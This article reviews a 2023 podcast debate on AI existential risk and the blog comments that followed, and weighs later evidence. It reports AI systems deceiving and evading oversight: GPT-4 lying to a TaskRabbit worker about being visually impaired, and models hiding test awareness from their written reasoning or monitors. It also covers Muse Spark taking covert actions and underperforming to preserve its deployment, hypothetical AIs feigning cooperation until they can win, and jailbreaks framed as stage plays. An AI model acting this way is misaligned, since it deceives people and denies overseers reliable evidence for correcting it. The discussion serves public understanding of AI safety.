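# How the 2023 Coleman Hughes roundtable on AI risk with Yudkowsky, Marcus and Aaronson was received

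## What the roundtable was and what each participant argued

"Will AI Destroy Us?" is a 2023 episode of the podcast Conversations with Coleman, in which the writer Coleman Hughes put that question to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gary Marcus and Scott Aaronson. They talked for about an hour and a half, mostly about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. They also discussed existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. All three guests thought AI could go catastrophically wrong, but they disagreed about how likely that was, whether there would be any warning, and what to do in the meantime.

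AI risk was already in the news. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 was then the leading large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text and picks up other abilities, such as writing code, in the process. That spring, more than a thousand scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a pause in the development of more powerful models. Marcus signed because he was worried about misinformation, according to Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023). Yudkowsky argued in TIME that a pause fell far short of what was needed (*Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, 2023).

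Yudkowsky had by then spent two decades on alignment. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and founded LessWrong, a forum where many AI-safety researchers write alongside the rationalist community, a movement of people interested in reasoning better. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, and was one of the best-known sceptics of LLMs. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who made his name in quantum computing. He was on leave at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety. His 2022 blog post *OpenAI!* announced a one-year leave, which had become two years by the time of the roundtable. One of the three guests was therefore working for the company whose product they spent much of the time discussing. Hughes used that product daily.

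The four met over video around the end of June. Paying subscribers could hear the recording first, because the public feed runs a week behind and carries advertisements, as Hughes explains at the start of the public version. Conversations With Coleman's *Will AI Destroy Us?* (2023) was released publicly on 28 July, with a listed length of 1 hour 31 minutes.

Aaronson posted a full transcript on his blog the next day, a Saturday, according to his *Archive for July, 2023*. He explains in *Will AI Destroy Us?* that he used a Python script to pull the automatic subtitles from YouTube, had GPT-4 turn them into readable dialogue, and corrected the result by hand. Some errors remained. One reader noticed that the transcript credited Marcus with a speech that wasn't his. The speaker was Hughes, beginning his main objection to Yudkowsky. In the account of Yudkowsky's proposed treaty, the posted text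 still has more powerful AIs trained "using lessons". A separate machine transcript of the audio has "using less compute", which fits the context.

### The three positions

Yudkowsky based his case on how little anyone understands modern AIs. Engineers grow them more than they build them, he said, and end up with enormous arrays of numbers that nobody can read. Nobody knows how to control which outcomes such a system pursues. If companies keep adding capability, he argued, they will eventually get a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and persuasion, with preferences that nobody chose. It could kill people without hating them, because they take up space and resources or might build a rival AI, or as a side effect of running so many power plants that the Earth's surface became too hot to live on.

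Yudkowsky proposed an international treaty under which every chip capable of training AI would go to a licensed, monitored data centre, and nobody would train a model more powerful than GPT-4. That limit might have to be lowered over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. If North Korea stole a shipment of chips and built a data centre, the signatories would have to be ready to destroy it with conventional weapons. Without that readiness, he argued, countries might refuse to sign for fear of giving someone else the advantage. In his TIME essay he had gone further, accepting some risk of nuclear exchange to stop large training runs. He did not object to powerful technology in general. If the worst AI could do was repeat the harm done by social media, he said, we should go ahead and take the gains.

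Marcus also expected machines to become smarter than people, though he would not commit to ten years or a thousand. But talk of machines "wanting" things seemed to him like anthropomorphism, and he thought extinction would be hard to bring about because there will be people in Antarctica and people who respond differently to a pathogen. He worried about mediocre intelligence with a great deal of power, such as a system that misreads its instructions while it has access to the internet and people's files. He mentioned that the spread of misinformation and giving such systems too much authority could cause an accidental nuclear war. He was shaken that Microsoft left Sydney, the early persona of its Bing chatbot, online after it had behaved so strangely, and he took this as evidence that companies could do as they liked.

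This is why Marcus was interested in governance. In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, he and Reuel had argued for a global body that spring, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea when he and Marcus testified to the US Senate in May. In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, Marcus lists what both men advocated there, including safety review before deployment, auditing and licensing. But he did not entirely trust the consensus. In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) worried that large companies would end up writing rules that protected them from competitors and did little for anybody else.

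Marcus thought research in the field was stuck. He considered LLMs useful for writing code but a dead end for alignment, because they are opaque and nobody can write explicit constraints into them. He preferred neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He compared the situation to early twentieth-century biology, when almost everyone assumed that genes were proteins. Progress came quickly after Oswald Avery's experiments showed otherwise.

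Aaronson declined to forecast what AI would be like in 2043. He thought it might want to replace humanity, keep us as pets, or go on helping us like a much better ChatGPT, and that all of these possibilities deserved consideration. He said that twenty years earlier he, like almost everyone else, would have been wrong about the present. He was optimistic about research because there were now powerful systems to experiment on, which had made alignment an empirical subject. He had known Yudkowsky's arguments since about 2006 but had never before seen what he could usefully do about them. In his 2022 post, he had already noted the irony that he grew hopeful over the same years in which Yudkowsky despaired. He called his outlook "reform AI alignment", and Filan (2023) had interviewed him about it in April on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

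Hughes asked Aaronson what an AI safety researcher does all day. Aaronson said he worked on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's output so that people can later identify the text as machine-made. Others worked on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley had studied a model trained to state falsehoods and found that an inner layer represented the truth before the output overrode it, which suggested a sort of lie detector. Other researchers tested models for dangerous capabilities. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, run by Aaronson's former student Paul Christiano, found that the model could not copy itself but could deceive people. The model hired a worker through TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and when the worker asked if it was a robot,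 it claimed to be visually impaired.

Aaronson saw this as ordinary scientific method, in which researchers facing a problem that is too hard look for a smaller one that is also unsolved. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had done that, and that its smaller problem was still unsolved. MIRI had looked for a way to build an agent with a switch between two goals. The agent would neither try to get the switch flipped nor try to stop it from being flipped, and would build the same switch into any copy of itself.

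### Would a dangerous AI give any warning?

Much of the argument was about Yudkowsky's claim that the first serious failure to align a superintelligence would kill everyone. He thought humanity would solve alignment if it had fifty years and unlimited retries. Science normally advances through optimistic people whose plans fail and who try again a little wiser, but he did not think anyone would be left to learn from this failure and try again.

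Hughes doubted that the danger would arrive all at once. He suggested that intelligence might have no sharp threshold, just as no single hair separates bald from not bald and no single pixel on a greyscale marks where white ends. The first AI slightly smarter than humans might be able to kill five people at most. He thought people would notice, work out how to intervene, and be better prepared for the next one.

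Yudkowsky said yes, if the AI is stupid enough to do it. He argued that by the same logic nobody would steal on a large scale, because you could hand people five dollars, see who pocketed it, and trust the rest with a billion. Aaronson pointed out that anyone who did steal a billion had probably shown some dishonesty earlier. Hughes then improved the analogy by supposing that the first fraud is for ten thousand dollars and that banks build defences in response. Cleverer fraudsters get round them and the banks build better ones, until the defences can stop the billion-dollar fraud.

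Yudkowsky's analogy is about inferring good character from good behaviour when little is at stake, which is a bad inference. Hughes's analogy is instead about learning from small failures, which requires only that some early systems be clumsy. To rebut it, Yudkowsky would also have to argue that lessons from clumsy systems no longer apply to competent ones.

Marcus took Yudkowsky to mean that everything is over the minute a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky answered that there is no such minute. Capability rises smoothly, but at some point an AI becomes smart enough to know not to act against humans too early. From then on, it is in its interest to cooperate until it expects to win. People therefore see only good behaviour when they most need to see bad behaviour, so even though capability rises gradually, there is a point past which good behaviour stops being evidence that the AI is safe.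 He allowed one exception. An AI that did not expect its successors to share its goals might act too soon and fail, or might even tell humans not to build them.

Marcus could not see why a very smart AI should be malicious or duplicitous. Yudkowsky said that intelligence didn't entail either, but that the AI would get as much as possible of whatever it wanted, and human survival would not be part of that. He argued that training for capability tends to produce goals even when nobody trains for them, much as natural selection selected only for reproduction but left humans wanting many other things. On whether a rule against annihilating the species could be hard-coded, Yudkowsky said, "We don't know how," and Marcus agreed. For Marcus, the main question was whether that problem would be solved before the smart machines arrived.

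Aaronson also argued that if GPT-10 were the first dangerous model, it would appear in a world full of GPT-9s, which people could use against it. Yudkowsky asked why GPT-9 would side with the humans. Aaronson admitted that it might not, but he would not treat that as certain. He said Yudkowsky's certainty was where he stopped agreeing, and Marcus said the same.

Marcus then argued for iteration. He said researchers could study simulations, or "model organisms", small systems that show the problem in a manageable form. They could also study human sociopaths, who are often bright and do not share our values. Yudkowsky asked what strategy an honest person with an IQ of 70 could invent to outwit a sociopath with an IQ of 130. Marcus thought this comparison was unfair, since many people with IQs of 150 could work on the problem together. Yudkowsky worried more generally that lessons from weaker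 systems would not necessarily carry over to a mind with its own reasons to lie.

If we live in a world with only one try, Aaronson then conceded, "then I think that we're screwed." Marcus agreed. This narrows the dispute considerably, since nobody on the programme argued that humanity could expect to get a superintelligence right the first time with current methods. Marcus and Aaronson rejected Yudkowsky's confidence that there will be only one try. Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect concealment from sufficiently capable systems, but he had not shown that we would learn too little from earlier systems.

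Marcus later suggested that until developers can control a version of GPT-4 that someone has deliberately made malicious, perhaps they should not build GPT-5, or at least not GPT-6. Yudkowsky objected that a smart enough AI would know which answer the testers were looking for. A model's recognition that it may be under test is now called evaluation awareness, and it makes the model's behaviour in tests weaker evidence. Marcus granted that passing the test would guarantee nothing, but said that failing it would still be a good reason to stop.

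Aaronson hoped for what he called legible warning bells, experimental results clear enough that everyone could agree a model was too dangerous to release. Yudkowsky asked what would happen after the lie detector went off. He expected people to carry on for fear that China would get ahead. Marcus shared that fear. Hughes's objection therefore depends on both a warning and a response to it, and Yudkowsky was pessimistic about both.

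### Shifting alliances

Aaronson enjoyed that any two of the guests could side against the third. He and Marcus opposed Yudkowsky on enforcement. Aaronson could imagine a threat so imminent that force would be justified, but he worried about causing one catastrophe while trying to prevent another, with airstrikes on data centres an obvious example. Marcus agreed that the world was nowhere near that point, but he still wanted governments to start drafting treaties straight away, as a dress rehearsal.

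Yudkowsky and Marcus disagreed with Aaronson about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model toward answers that human raters prefer. Hughes had asked whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were a decentralised way of aligning ChatGPT. Aaronson explained that hundreds of contractors had rated tens of thousands of outputs before the public release, and that this gave the model at least a semblance of morality. He added that Yudkowsky would call it a fig leaf, and Marcus agreed that it was "pretty fig-leafy."

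Marcus and Yudkowsky had nearly opposite reasons. Marcus pointed to jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into breaking its own rules. GPT-4 would refuse to explain how to build a bomb but then help with a realistic play in which a character builds one, which he took to mean that it had not really understood the rule. Yudkowsky thought understanding was the easy part, because what makes a rater press thumbs up is a question of fact that a smart enough system will work out. He said the AI that kills everyone will know the difference between a recipe and a stage play. He thought whether it would care was a separate question, and that by default it obviously would not.

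Marcus was less positive than the other two about GPT-4's effects so far. He argued that nobody could yet say whether the model was net positive or net negative, because so little was known about how people would use it, and he worried about attempts to manipulate American elections. Yudkowsky replied that you have to have a guess, and his was net positive. Aaronson did not make an overall judgment, but he too stressed the benefits. The clearest concrete harm he could see was tens of millions of students cheating on assignments. His example of a benefit was that he had gone back to programming after about twenty years away, because GPT would write the code for him.

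Hughes gave the last word to Aaronson, who said that the case for more alignment research was now a slam dunk but that everything else remained highly uncertain. Marcus endorsed the whole speech, though he said he rarely agreed with Aaronson by email. Yudkowsky did not endorse it. He said that two decades of work had given him a sense of the roadmap, and that humanity was falling enormously behind on it and needed to back off.

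## Readers' objections on Aaronson's blog, and how they hold up

Readers argued with all three guests in the comments under Aaronson's transcript, though mostly with Yudkowsky. Of the thread's 92 entries, 74 are from readers, fourteen are Aaronson's own, and four are automatic notices that another site had linked to the post. Five people wrote 32 of the reader comments. Much of the thread is about other subjects. Half of the last thirty entries discuss whether models can learn from machine-generated data, or a paper that claimed to prove human-level AI computationally out of reach. One commenter, JimV, gave up about halfway through the transcript. Because the commenters already read a theoretical computer scientist's blog, the thread is poor evidence about Hughes's listeners, though it is decent evidence of which arguments failed to convince technically minded readers.

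### Which warning should stop research?

A reader called Shmi thought the guests mainly disagreed about the "fire alarm", the sign that all research into more capable systems should stop. On Shmi's account, Yudkowsky thinks GPT-4 was already that sign. Marcus thinks GPT-4 isn't a step toward general intelligence, so there is little to worry about yet. Aaronson thinks we are nowhere close, so cautious research can continue.

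The alarm may well be the crux, but the transcript supports only part of this summary. Yudkowsky did want to stop at GPT-4, but his reason was that nobody knows how fast capabilities grow past that point, not that GPT-4 had set off an alarm. He agreed that GPT-4 very likely couldn't kill everyone, and he guessed that GPT-5 wouldn't either. Marcus did doubt that GPT-4 led anywhere, but he was clearly worried, and he himself suggested holding back its successors until developers could control a malicious version of GPT-4. "Nowhere close" fits Marcus better than Aaronson, who spoke of "unbelievably enormous error bars" and wanted developers to choose their warning bells in advance.

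One reader, Shmi, complained that the conversation veered into politics just as it reached the technical crux. But a warning is useful only if people stop when they get it, so the politics was part of the crux. Another reader, ExPhysProf, addressed the politics, arguing that humanity never acts until it is too late and citing France and Britain in the early 1930s and the present response to climate change. Aaronson answered that if people are complacent, that is all the more reason to rouse them. ExPhysProf replied that no plan should rely on a response that experience shows never happens, and did not want to shut anything down.

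That conclusion doesn't follow. If people react late, that mostly weakens the hope of stopping at a warning, and it strengthens Yudkowsky's case for stopping beforehand. (His treaty has the same problem, since it also needs people to act early.) *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, mentions recent incidents in which AI systems did not behave as intended, including one during the institute's own testing. Development has continued regardless. Yudkowsky predicted this sort of response, although he and Aaronson were discussing much plainer evidence, such as a lie detector catching an AI that was planning to kill people.

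### Can a model hide its intentions?

Antoine Deleforge could never follow the step in Yudkowsky's argument where the AI is clever enough to conceal how clever it is. He thought this would require the AI to step outside its own hardware. People can read and change any number in a model without affecting their own functioning, but the model can't do this to itself. Even "lying about lying" would be a series of computations in the network that people could, at least in principle, detect. Deleforge suspected a fundamental limit on how far any system can analyse and modify what it runs on, something like Russell's paradox in set theory, but had no formal argument for it. Two other readers agreed. Aaronson did not reply.

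Deleforge is right that researchers can read every number in a model, and this access makes interpretability research possible. But Yudkowsky's complaint was that nobody can decode what the numbers mean. A model also wouldn't need control over its own hardware to conceal something, just as a person can keep a secret without knowing which neurons store it. It would only need to do the relevant computation in a form that the detectors miss. Yudkowsky had said in the roundtable that a smart enough AI would route its thoughts around the lie detector, and training might produce the same result without the AI planning it.

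Testers have since collected a good deal of evidence on the related question of whether models notice that they are being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reviews it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, voiced suspicion that it was being tested 10 to 15% of the time in behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a rise from 2% to 20.6%. The testing organisation Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

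Those figures cover only cases where a model's written output mentions a possible test. For a later model, Mythos, Anthropic also examined the network's internal activity, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity, and a second language model that turns it into sentences. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, 7.6% of the turns in behavioural audits showed awareness of a test, and in most of those Mythos had written nothing about it. Sometimes the second model produced the sentence "this appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation" while Mythos's written reasoning contained no hint of a test.

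This partly supports Deleforge, because outside observers did find something that the model's own words left out, but nobody knows how much the tools missed. A linear probe misses anything the network represents nonlinearly, and the second model can hallucinate. The likely cause of the omission is also a problem for Deleforge's argument. Anthropic had accidentally trained against the written reasoning in about 7.8% of episodes, which may have taught Mythos to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. If so, ordinary training was enough to produce concealment, without the model needing to analyse its own substrate.

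In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes one partial remedy, simulated use in which models suspect a test about as often as they do in real use, which is not true of traditional tests. That should help with a model that behaves well only when it spots a test, but not with one that behaves well everywhere until it expects to win.

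Bill Benzon doubted the deception story for a different reason. He pointed out that an LLM starts every session from the same model and keeps no log of what it did in earlier ones, so it doesn't know what it is capable of. He couldn't see how GPT-8 or GPT-10 would develop the sense of self that deception requires.

Benzon was right about the LLMs of 2023, but a model can recognise its situation without remembering its past. When Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps set to tempt a model into misbehaving. It could have learned that in training. Copies of a model also don't need shared memories to act alike. If the weights lead one copy to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, they will lead the others to do the same. The premise is also out of date, since ChatGPT has been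 able to carry notes between conversations since 2024, and AI agents now work through long tasks in which they can look back at what they have done. Benzon's argument still has some force against a plan that takes months and has to adapt to events, because that would need a record somewhere, and people might find a record more easily than a thought.

Models can now recognise a test, which is an ability that Yudkowsky's scenario needs. That doesn't show that current models are biding their time, because the scenario also needs a motive, which readers argued about separately.

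### How many possible goals are bad for humans?

Del objected that doom requires several things all to go wrong. Somebody has to build an AI smart enough to kill everyone, and that AI has to make long-term plans driven by its wants, want to kill all humans, and produce successors and get them running in the real world. Del couldn't see how Yudkowsky could be so certain of doom when the failure of any one of these conditions would prevent it.

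Arguments like this are easy to overrate. Five steps at 80% each give about a 33% chance that all five happen, while five steps at 95% give about 77%, so the result depends heavily on the probability given to each step. Each probability also has to be conditional on the earlier steps, and an AI that can make good long-term plans is presumably more likely to be good at copying itself. Del also includes a step that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need, which is that the AI wants humans dead. The objection is still a fair complaint about certainty, since even 77% is far from the near-certainty that Yudkowsky claimed on present technology.

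GullibleCynic defended Yudkowsky by analogy with entropy. A room has many more ways to be untidy than tidy, and likewise many more goals lead to doom than don't. Since nobody knows what goal to give an AI or can reliably set it, we would need dumb luck to get a good one. ExPhysProf had drawn the opposite conclusion from our ignorance about AI. We understand a superintelligence no better than a chimpanzee understands an interest in quantum computing, so destroying humanity must be "of measure zero" among all the ideas a superintelligence might have. ExPhysProf thought it infinitely more likely that AI would help humanity narrowly get through the climate crisis.

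Aaronson asked how the hell someone could get from total ignorance to a probability of zero. He pointed out that the AI might get rid of humans as a by-product of remaking the universe in some other way, so it's a mistake to count only the goals that mention destroying us. But he said he kept asking Yudkowsky the same question, who was just as sure that the probability was close to one.

Another reader, Ilio, thought the answer depended on how one samples networks. Yudkowsky would be right about a network picked at random from all possible networks, and ExPhysProf about one picked from those that have survived appropriate testing. Aaronson replied that neither was quite the relevant distribution. He said we need to know which values are likely in a system that is intelligent enough to pursue values at all and was made intelligent by one of the methods we know. He was sceptical of anyone who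 claimed to know this.

Aaronson's reply seems right, and it seriously weakens the entropy argument. Physicists have a principled way to count the arrangements of a gas, but nobody has one for goals, so "most goals" means nothing until someone chooses how to count them. Developers also don't pick goals at random. Ilio's alternative is weaker than it looks too, because passing a test only shows that a model does well under similar conditions. Models with quite different goals can all pass, especially if they can detect that they are being tested. But not knowing the distribution of goals is no reason to think the risk is small, and Yudkowsky also argues, without relying on counting, that a very wide range of goals would be easier to achieve with more resources and no human interference. One could accept that and still doubt that training will produce an AI that pursues any goal so single-mindedly.

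Danylo Yakymenko complained that people who expect doom treat a benevolent superintelligence as impossible, and compared such an AI to the Christian God, who is also far more powerful than us and incomprehensible to us. But Yudkowsky thinks a benevolent superintelligence is possible. When Hughes asked him about it, he said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future you could probably build one that gave humanity a glorious future. He thought the difficulty was doing it in real life, on the first try.

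### Does intelligence bring wants with it?

Uspring wondered why neither Aaronson nor Marcus had challenged Yudkowsky's account of where an AI's goals come from. Yudkowsky had said that humans want things because "wanting things is an effective way of getting things", and that intelligence is a very effective way of wanting. Uspring called the first claim circular, because something you don't want isn't one of your goals. Evolution produced both wanting and intelligence, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. If intelligence came with its own motives, that would contradict the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky accepts.

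The charge that Yudkowsky contradicted the orthogonality thesis fails. The thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A brilliant AI could devote itself to curing diseases or to making paperclips, and its brilliance wouldn't make it see paperclips as a silly thing to care about. Yudkowsky claimed in the roundtable that training for capability tends to produce a system with *some* goals, which is compatible with the thesis because it leaves open what those goals are. Some intermediate aims, such as getting resources, might turn up repeatedly because they help with so many different ends, and this is compatible with the thesis too.

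The charge of circularity applies more to Yudkowsky's wording than to his idea. Animals that wanted food and sex reproduced more than animals that wanted nothing, but this isn't a tautology, because it could have been false, for instance if fixed reflexes had worked just as well.

Uspring's point about causation is the strongest of the three. Yudkowsky was generalising from evolution to a very different process, and Uspring had a rival explanation, that ChatGPT's motives reflect those in its training text. Evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI found that reasoning about the "meta" aspects of a scenario increased in o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, so imitation of text doesn't explain everything. But that reasoning is a habit of thought and might not amount to a goal. In Apollo's tests, Muse Spark took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to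 preserve its deployment. This could be the kind of goal Yudkowsky expected, or it could be imitation, since there are many stories about AIs that don't want to be switched off.

### Misuse and widely available models

Yakymenko found Yudkowsky's position annoying for another reason. He argued that people have done all the greatest evil on Earth on purpose, and that the biggest danger was powerful people using AI to do more of it. Shmi agreed that this was one of the bigger near-term threats, but said it couldn't cause extinction because we more or less understand humans, even evil ones. That reason is weak, since understanding someone's motives doesn't limit what they can do with a weapon. Marcus's doubt that anything could reach every last person is a better reason to think misuse wouldn't cause extinction. Marcus had also brought up election interference, so the guests had not ignored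 misuse.

Andrew thought the whole debate had assumed that a few big companies would keep control of AI, making it possible to regulate. One superintelligence under careful watch might be safe enough, but the risk is greater if any tech-savvy kid can make one and there are millions, all slightly different. If a million of them each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of going rogue, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

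Real systems wouldn't be independent, as many would be copies or close variants, and the well-behaved ones might help contain the rogue ones. Aaronson had made a similar point about using GPT-9 against GPT-10. Still, this was one of the more useful objections in the thread because it applies to both the optimists and Yudkowsky. Marcus and Aaronson wanted to learn from each model before building the next, which is hard if thousands of people are building them. Yudkowsky's treaty doesn't assume that only a few companies are building AI, but a limit on training does nothing about a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

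### Do companies use safety to shut out competitors?

Adam Treat focused less on whether the arguments were right than on who benefited from them. He alleged that the tech giants were using fear of AI to get rules that would stifle competition, and to distract the public from more useful regulation. Marcus had voiced a milder form of this worry in the roundtable. Another reader, Seth Finkelstein, doubted that the US Constitution would allow the kind of regulation Yudkowsky wanted or that Congress would pass it, so he didn't think it was a real plan for regulatory capture. But he did think talk of extinction was a clever distraction from rules that might affect profits.

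Aaronson replied that he had met a large fraction of the people in AI safety and was very confident that Treat was wrong about their motives. He added that Sam Altman had no equity in OpenAI and was already rich. Treat then pointed to OpenAI's secrecy. In its report on GPT-4, the company cited both safety and the "competitive landscape" as reasons for withholding technical details, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had told a reporter that competition was the more important reason at the time. Treat said he wasn't alleging a conspiracy, because people can start out sincere and then lie to themselves once money is involved.

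Aaronson said that most people in alignment consider it reckless to publish the details of powerful models, while many people in AI ethics consider it irresponsible to withhold them. He said OpenAI was trying to satisfy both groups and satisfying neither. He added that if the alignment people held secret meetings to laugh at those who believed them, he had not been invited to one in a year of working there. Treat joked that he believed Aaronson, who wouldn't have been invited because he would have told everyone. Treat then disclosed that he was an early equity owner in a company devoted to open-source LLMs.

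Each of them therefore had a stake in the question, though Treat, to his credit, raised his own. The Sutskever quotation is good evidence that competition drove OpenAI's secrecy, but it isn't evidence that anyone was faking their fear of AI. Treat's weaker claim, about self-deception, is hard to refute by meeting people, because someone who has deceived themselves will seem sincere. A rule can also entrench the largest companies even when everyone who supports it means well, so it is better to examine the rule's text than its supporters' character. None of this weakens Yudkowsky's argument, since he wasn't selling a model and his proposal would have stopped OpenAI from training anything more powerful than the model it already had.

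### Can GPT-4 play chess?

Marcus's favourite evidence against GPT-4 was chess. He said GPT-4 had been trained on the rules and a huge number of games but had never learned the rules. It would play a memorised opening, but after about fifteen moves its play would deteriorate, often into illegal moves. A reader, DavidC, had seen experts make similar claims twice that day, so he wrote up his own test as "GPT4 can play chess". He concluded that GPT-4 had some general reasoning ability and that chess was a neat example of it. JimV added that the average human doesn't play well without years of practice either.

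Other people's tests soon gave conflicting results. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's Elo rating at around 1000 with the right prompt. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. Slatton (2023) had hoped to get a bot of about that strength out of GPT-4 but "totally failed". Even with detailed prompts and descriptions of the board, GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looks only one move ahead.

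In September 2023, however, Slatton tried gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a text instead of answering in a chat, and it played chess at a rating of about 1800. It beat the engine Stockfish at a level rated 1700 and never attempted an illegal move. This weakens Marcus's general point, since a language model evidently could learn the rules from text, but it doesn't show that DavidC was right about GPT-4. The chat format may explain the difference. Willison (2024) summarises a theory by the blogger Dynomight that presenting the task as a conversation sharply reduces the quality of the moves.

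The problem persisted in later chat models. *ChessArena* (2025) found much room for improvement, especially when the models weren't given a list of legal moves. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than fifty models and found that only the most powerful reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. OpenAI's o3, on its low setting, was rated 758. A Princeton model called Queen reached 2697 in 2026, but it contains a network taken from a chess engine. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen lost all 32 games it played without this network.

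These ratings come from different set-ups and aren't strictly comparable. Even so, it would be odd to conclude that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was a better general reasoner than o3, and *LLM CHESS* notes that the strongest models reason far more impressively in other domains than at chess. DavidC and Marcus were both reading too much into one game. Hughes had reason to say on the programme that examples like this were cherry-picked.

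## Who argued best: verdicts at the time and evidence since

Hughes did not hold a vote or poll his listeners, so nobody knows whether the roundtable changed many minds. At the end he asked people to review the podcast, comment on social media or email him. The verdicts below come from a few people who wrote one down, and hardly any of these people named a winner. They mostly judged whether the conversation was worth having or complained about how certain Yudkowsky was.

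Zvi Mowshowitz gave the shortest verdict in August 2023, in one of his long weekly reviews of AI news on LessWrong, calling the roundtable "fine, but duplicative and inessential." His one-line entry named only Yudkowsky and Aaronson as guests. In the same review, he made twenty notes on an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which he kept pausing so as not to miss anything. He also said that an interview with Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, had left him more optimistic.

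Mowshowitz was judging news value more than argument. Amodei and Leike held leadership roles, and outsiders wanted to know what they were planning. Yudkowsky's views had been public for two decades, and readers of a weekly AI news review had probably seen them many times. Hughes more or less conceded this in his introduction when he said the topic had been "beaten to death on certain corners of the internet," presumably including LessWrong.

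### What blog readers made of the guests

Readers of Aaronson's blog were warmer. Ilio called it one of the best conversations on the topic ever. Qwerty, who was halfway through, thought it superb and gave much of the credit to Hughes, "a calm coherent thinker." WA listened to the podcast and thoroughly enjoyed it. Chris Lawnsby, who has a young daughter and worries about AI, felt marginally better knowing that people like Aaronson were working on the problem. These readers already followed one of the guests, so their enthusiasm isn't very surprising.

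JimV, who gave up partway, complained that the discussion "seemed to go on and on over the same ground" and that podcasts are a bad way to discuss complicated issues, even with experts. The complaint has some merit, since Marcus and Yudkowsky returned at least three times to whether humanity would get more than one try, and each time they stopped in roughly the same place.

JimV also thought that people who debate AI rarely seem to know much about how human intelligence develops. The example was a television programme in which a man showed a five-year-old a card that was black on one side and white on the other. When he held the black side towards her and asked what colour he saw, she said black. The complaint is odd given that Marcus is a cognitive scientist, though he made little use of that background on air.

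Yudkowsky's certainty bothered even people who enjoyed the programme. WA found it "a bit too strong." A reader called fred objected that Yudkowsky kept saying we're all dead, which without details is eventually true of everyone, with or without AI. The same reader guessed that humanity would become irrelevant and fade away over many generations, much as birth rates have already fallen in rich countries.

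Yudkowsky had tried to preempt this. He told the other guests that he only wanted viewers to accept that somebody might reach more extreme probabilities after studying a problem for another couple of decades. He wasn't asking anyone to share his certainty. That's a fair reason to hear him out but not to believe him, because long study can make people more confident whether or not they are right. As Aaronson remarked in the comments, leading people in AI safety often disagree vehemently with one another.

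David Wecker made the more interesting criticism that Yudkowsky had left out one of his better arguments. Wecker had expected him to dwell on the possibility that an AI's intelligence would grow geometrically. Yudkowsky did touch on this, asking how fast things would snowball once AI became better than humanity at building the next AI, and suggesting there might be no time for further public debate. Nobody took this up, and he didn't press it.

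Yudkowsky probably should have argued from the speed of AI self-improvement instead of from concealment. Hughes objected that people would build better defences after each small disaster, which requires some time between disasters. If AIs were improving themselves very quickly, there might not be enough time, even if none of them ever hid anything. Concealment is harder to establish because it depends on what the AI wants and how well it can predict its own future. Yudkowsky would, however, have had to defend the claim about speed.

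Aaronson got the rudest review, which he himself quoted among the reactions he was grateful for: "Skipping all the bits where Aaronson talks made this almost bearable to watch." A reader named Karl had a more useful complaint. When the guests discussed whether a model's good behaviour carries over to situations unlike its training, Aaronson said he was working on that. Karl pointed out that Aaronson had said so several times without giving details, and always talked about watermarking instead.

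Aaronson answered that he was free to discuss the work, and had done so in lectures, but preferred to wait until he had a cohesive enough story for a research paper. He was used to quantum computing projects that took years, and admitted that AI moved much faster. His reply somewhat supports Yudkowsky, who had said on air that researchers would make progress even in the worlds where everyone dies, and that the question was whether they could make enough progress fast enough.

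An anonymous reader wanted more balance from people who build AI and face alignment "directly in the trenches." The reader compared Yudkowsky to a startup founder who is great at raising money and has no doubt that everyone will want drones to walk their dogs. Aaronson worked at OpenAI, but he described himself as a relative newcomer to safety research, and his examples of experiments on models mostly came from other people. Someone who had trained large models might have been able to tell Hughes how developers notice and respond to problems.

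### Marcus on and off the programme

Hughes had kept the discussion friendly, and starspawn0 noticed the contrast with Twitter, where Marcus had just got into a fight about the paper "GPT-4 Can't Reason." The programmer Jeremy Howard had reported that GPT-4, given custom instructions, got the paper's first three examples right. Marcus called Howard's tweet "a perfect encapsulation of what is wrong with the culture of AI today." When Howard objected, Marcus apologised and said he had meant to attack a common trope, not Howard. Howard called Marcus a bully and asked him to stop.

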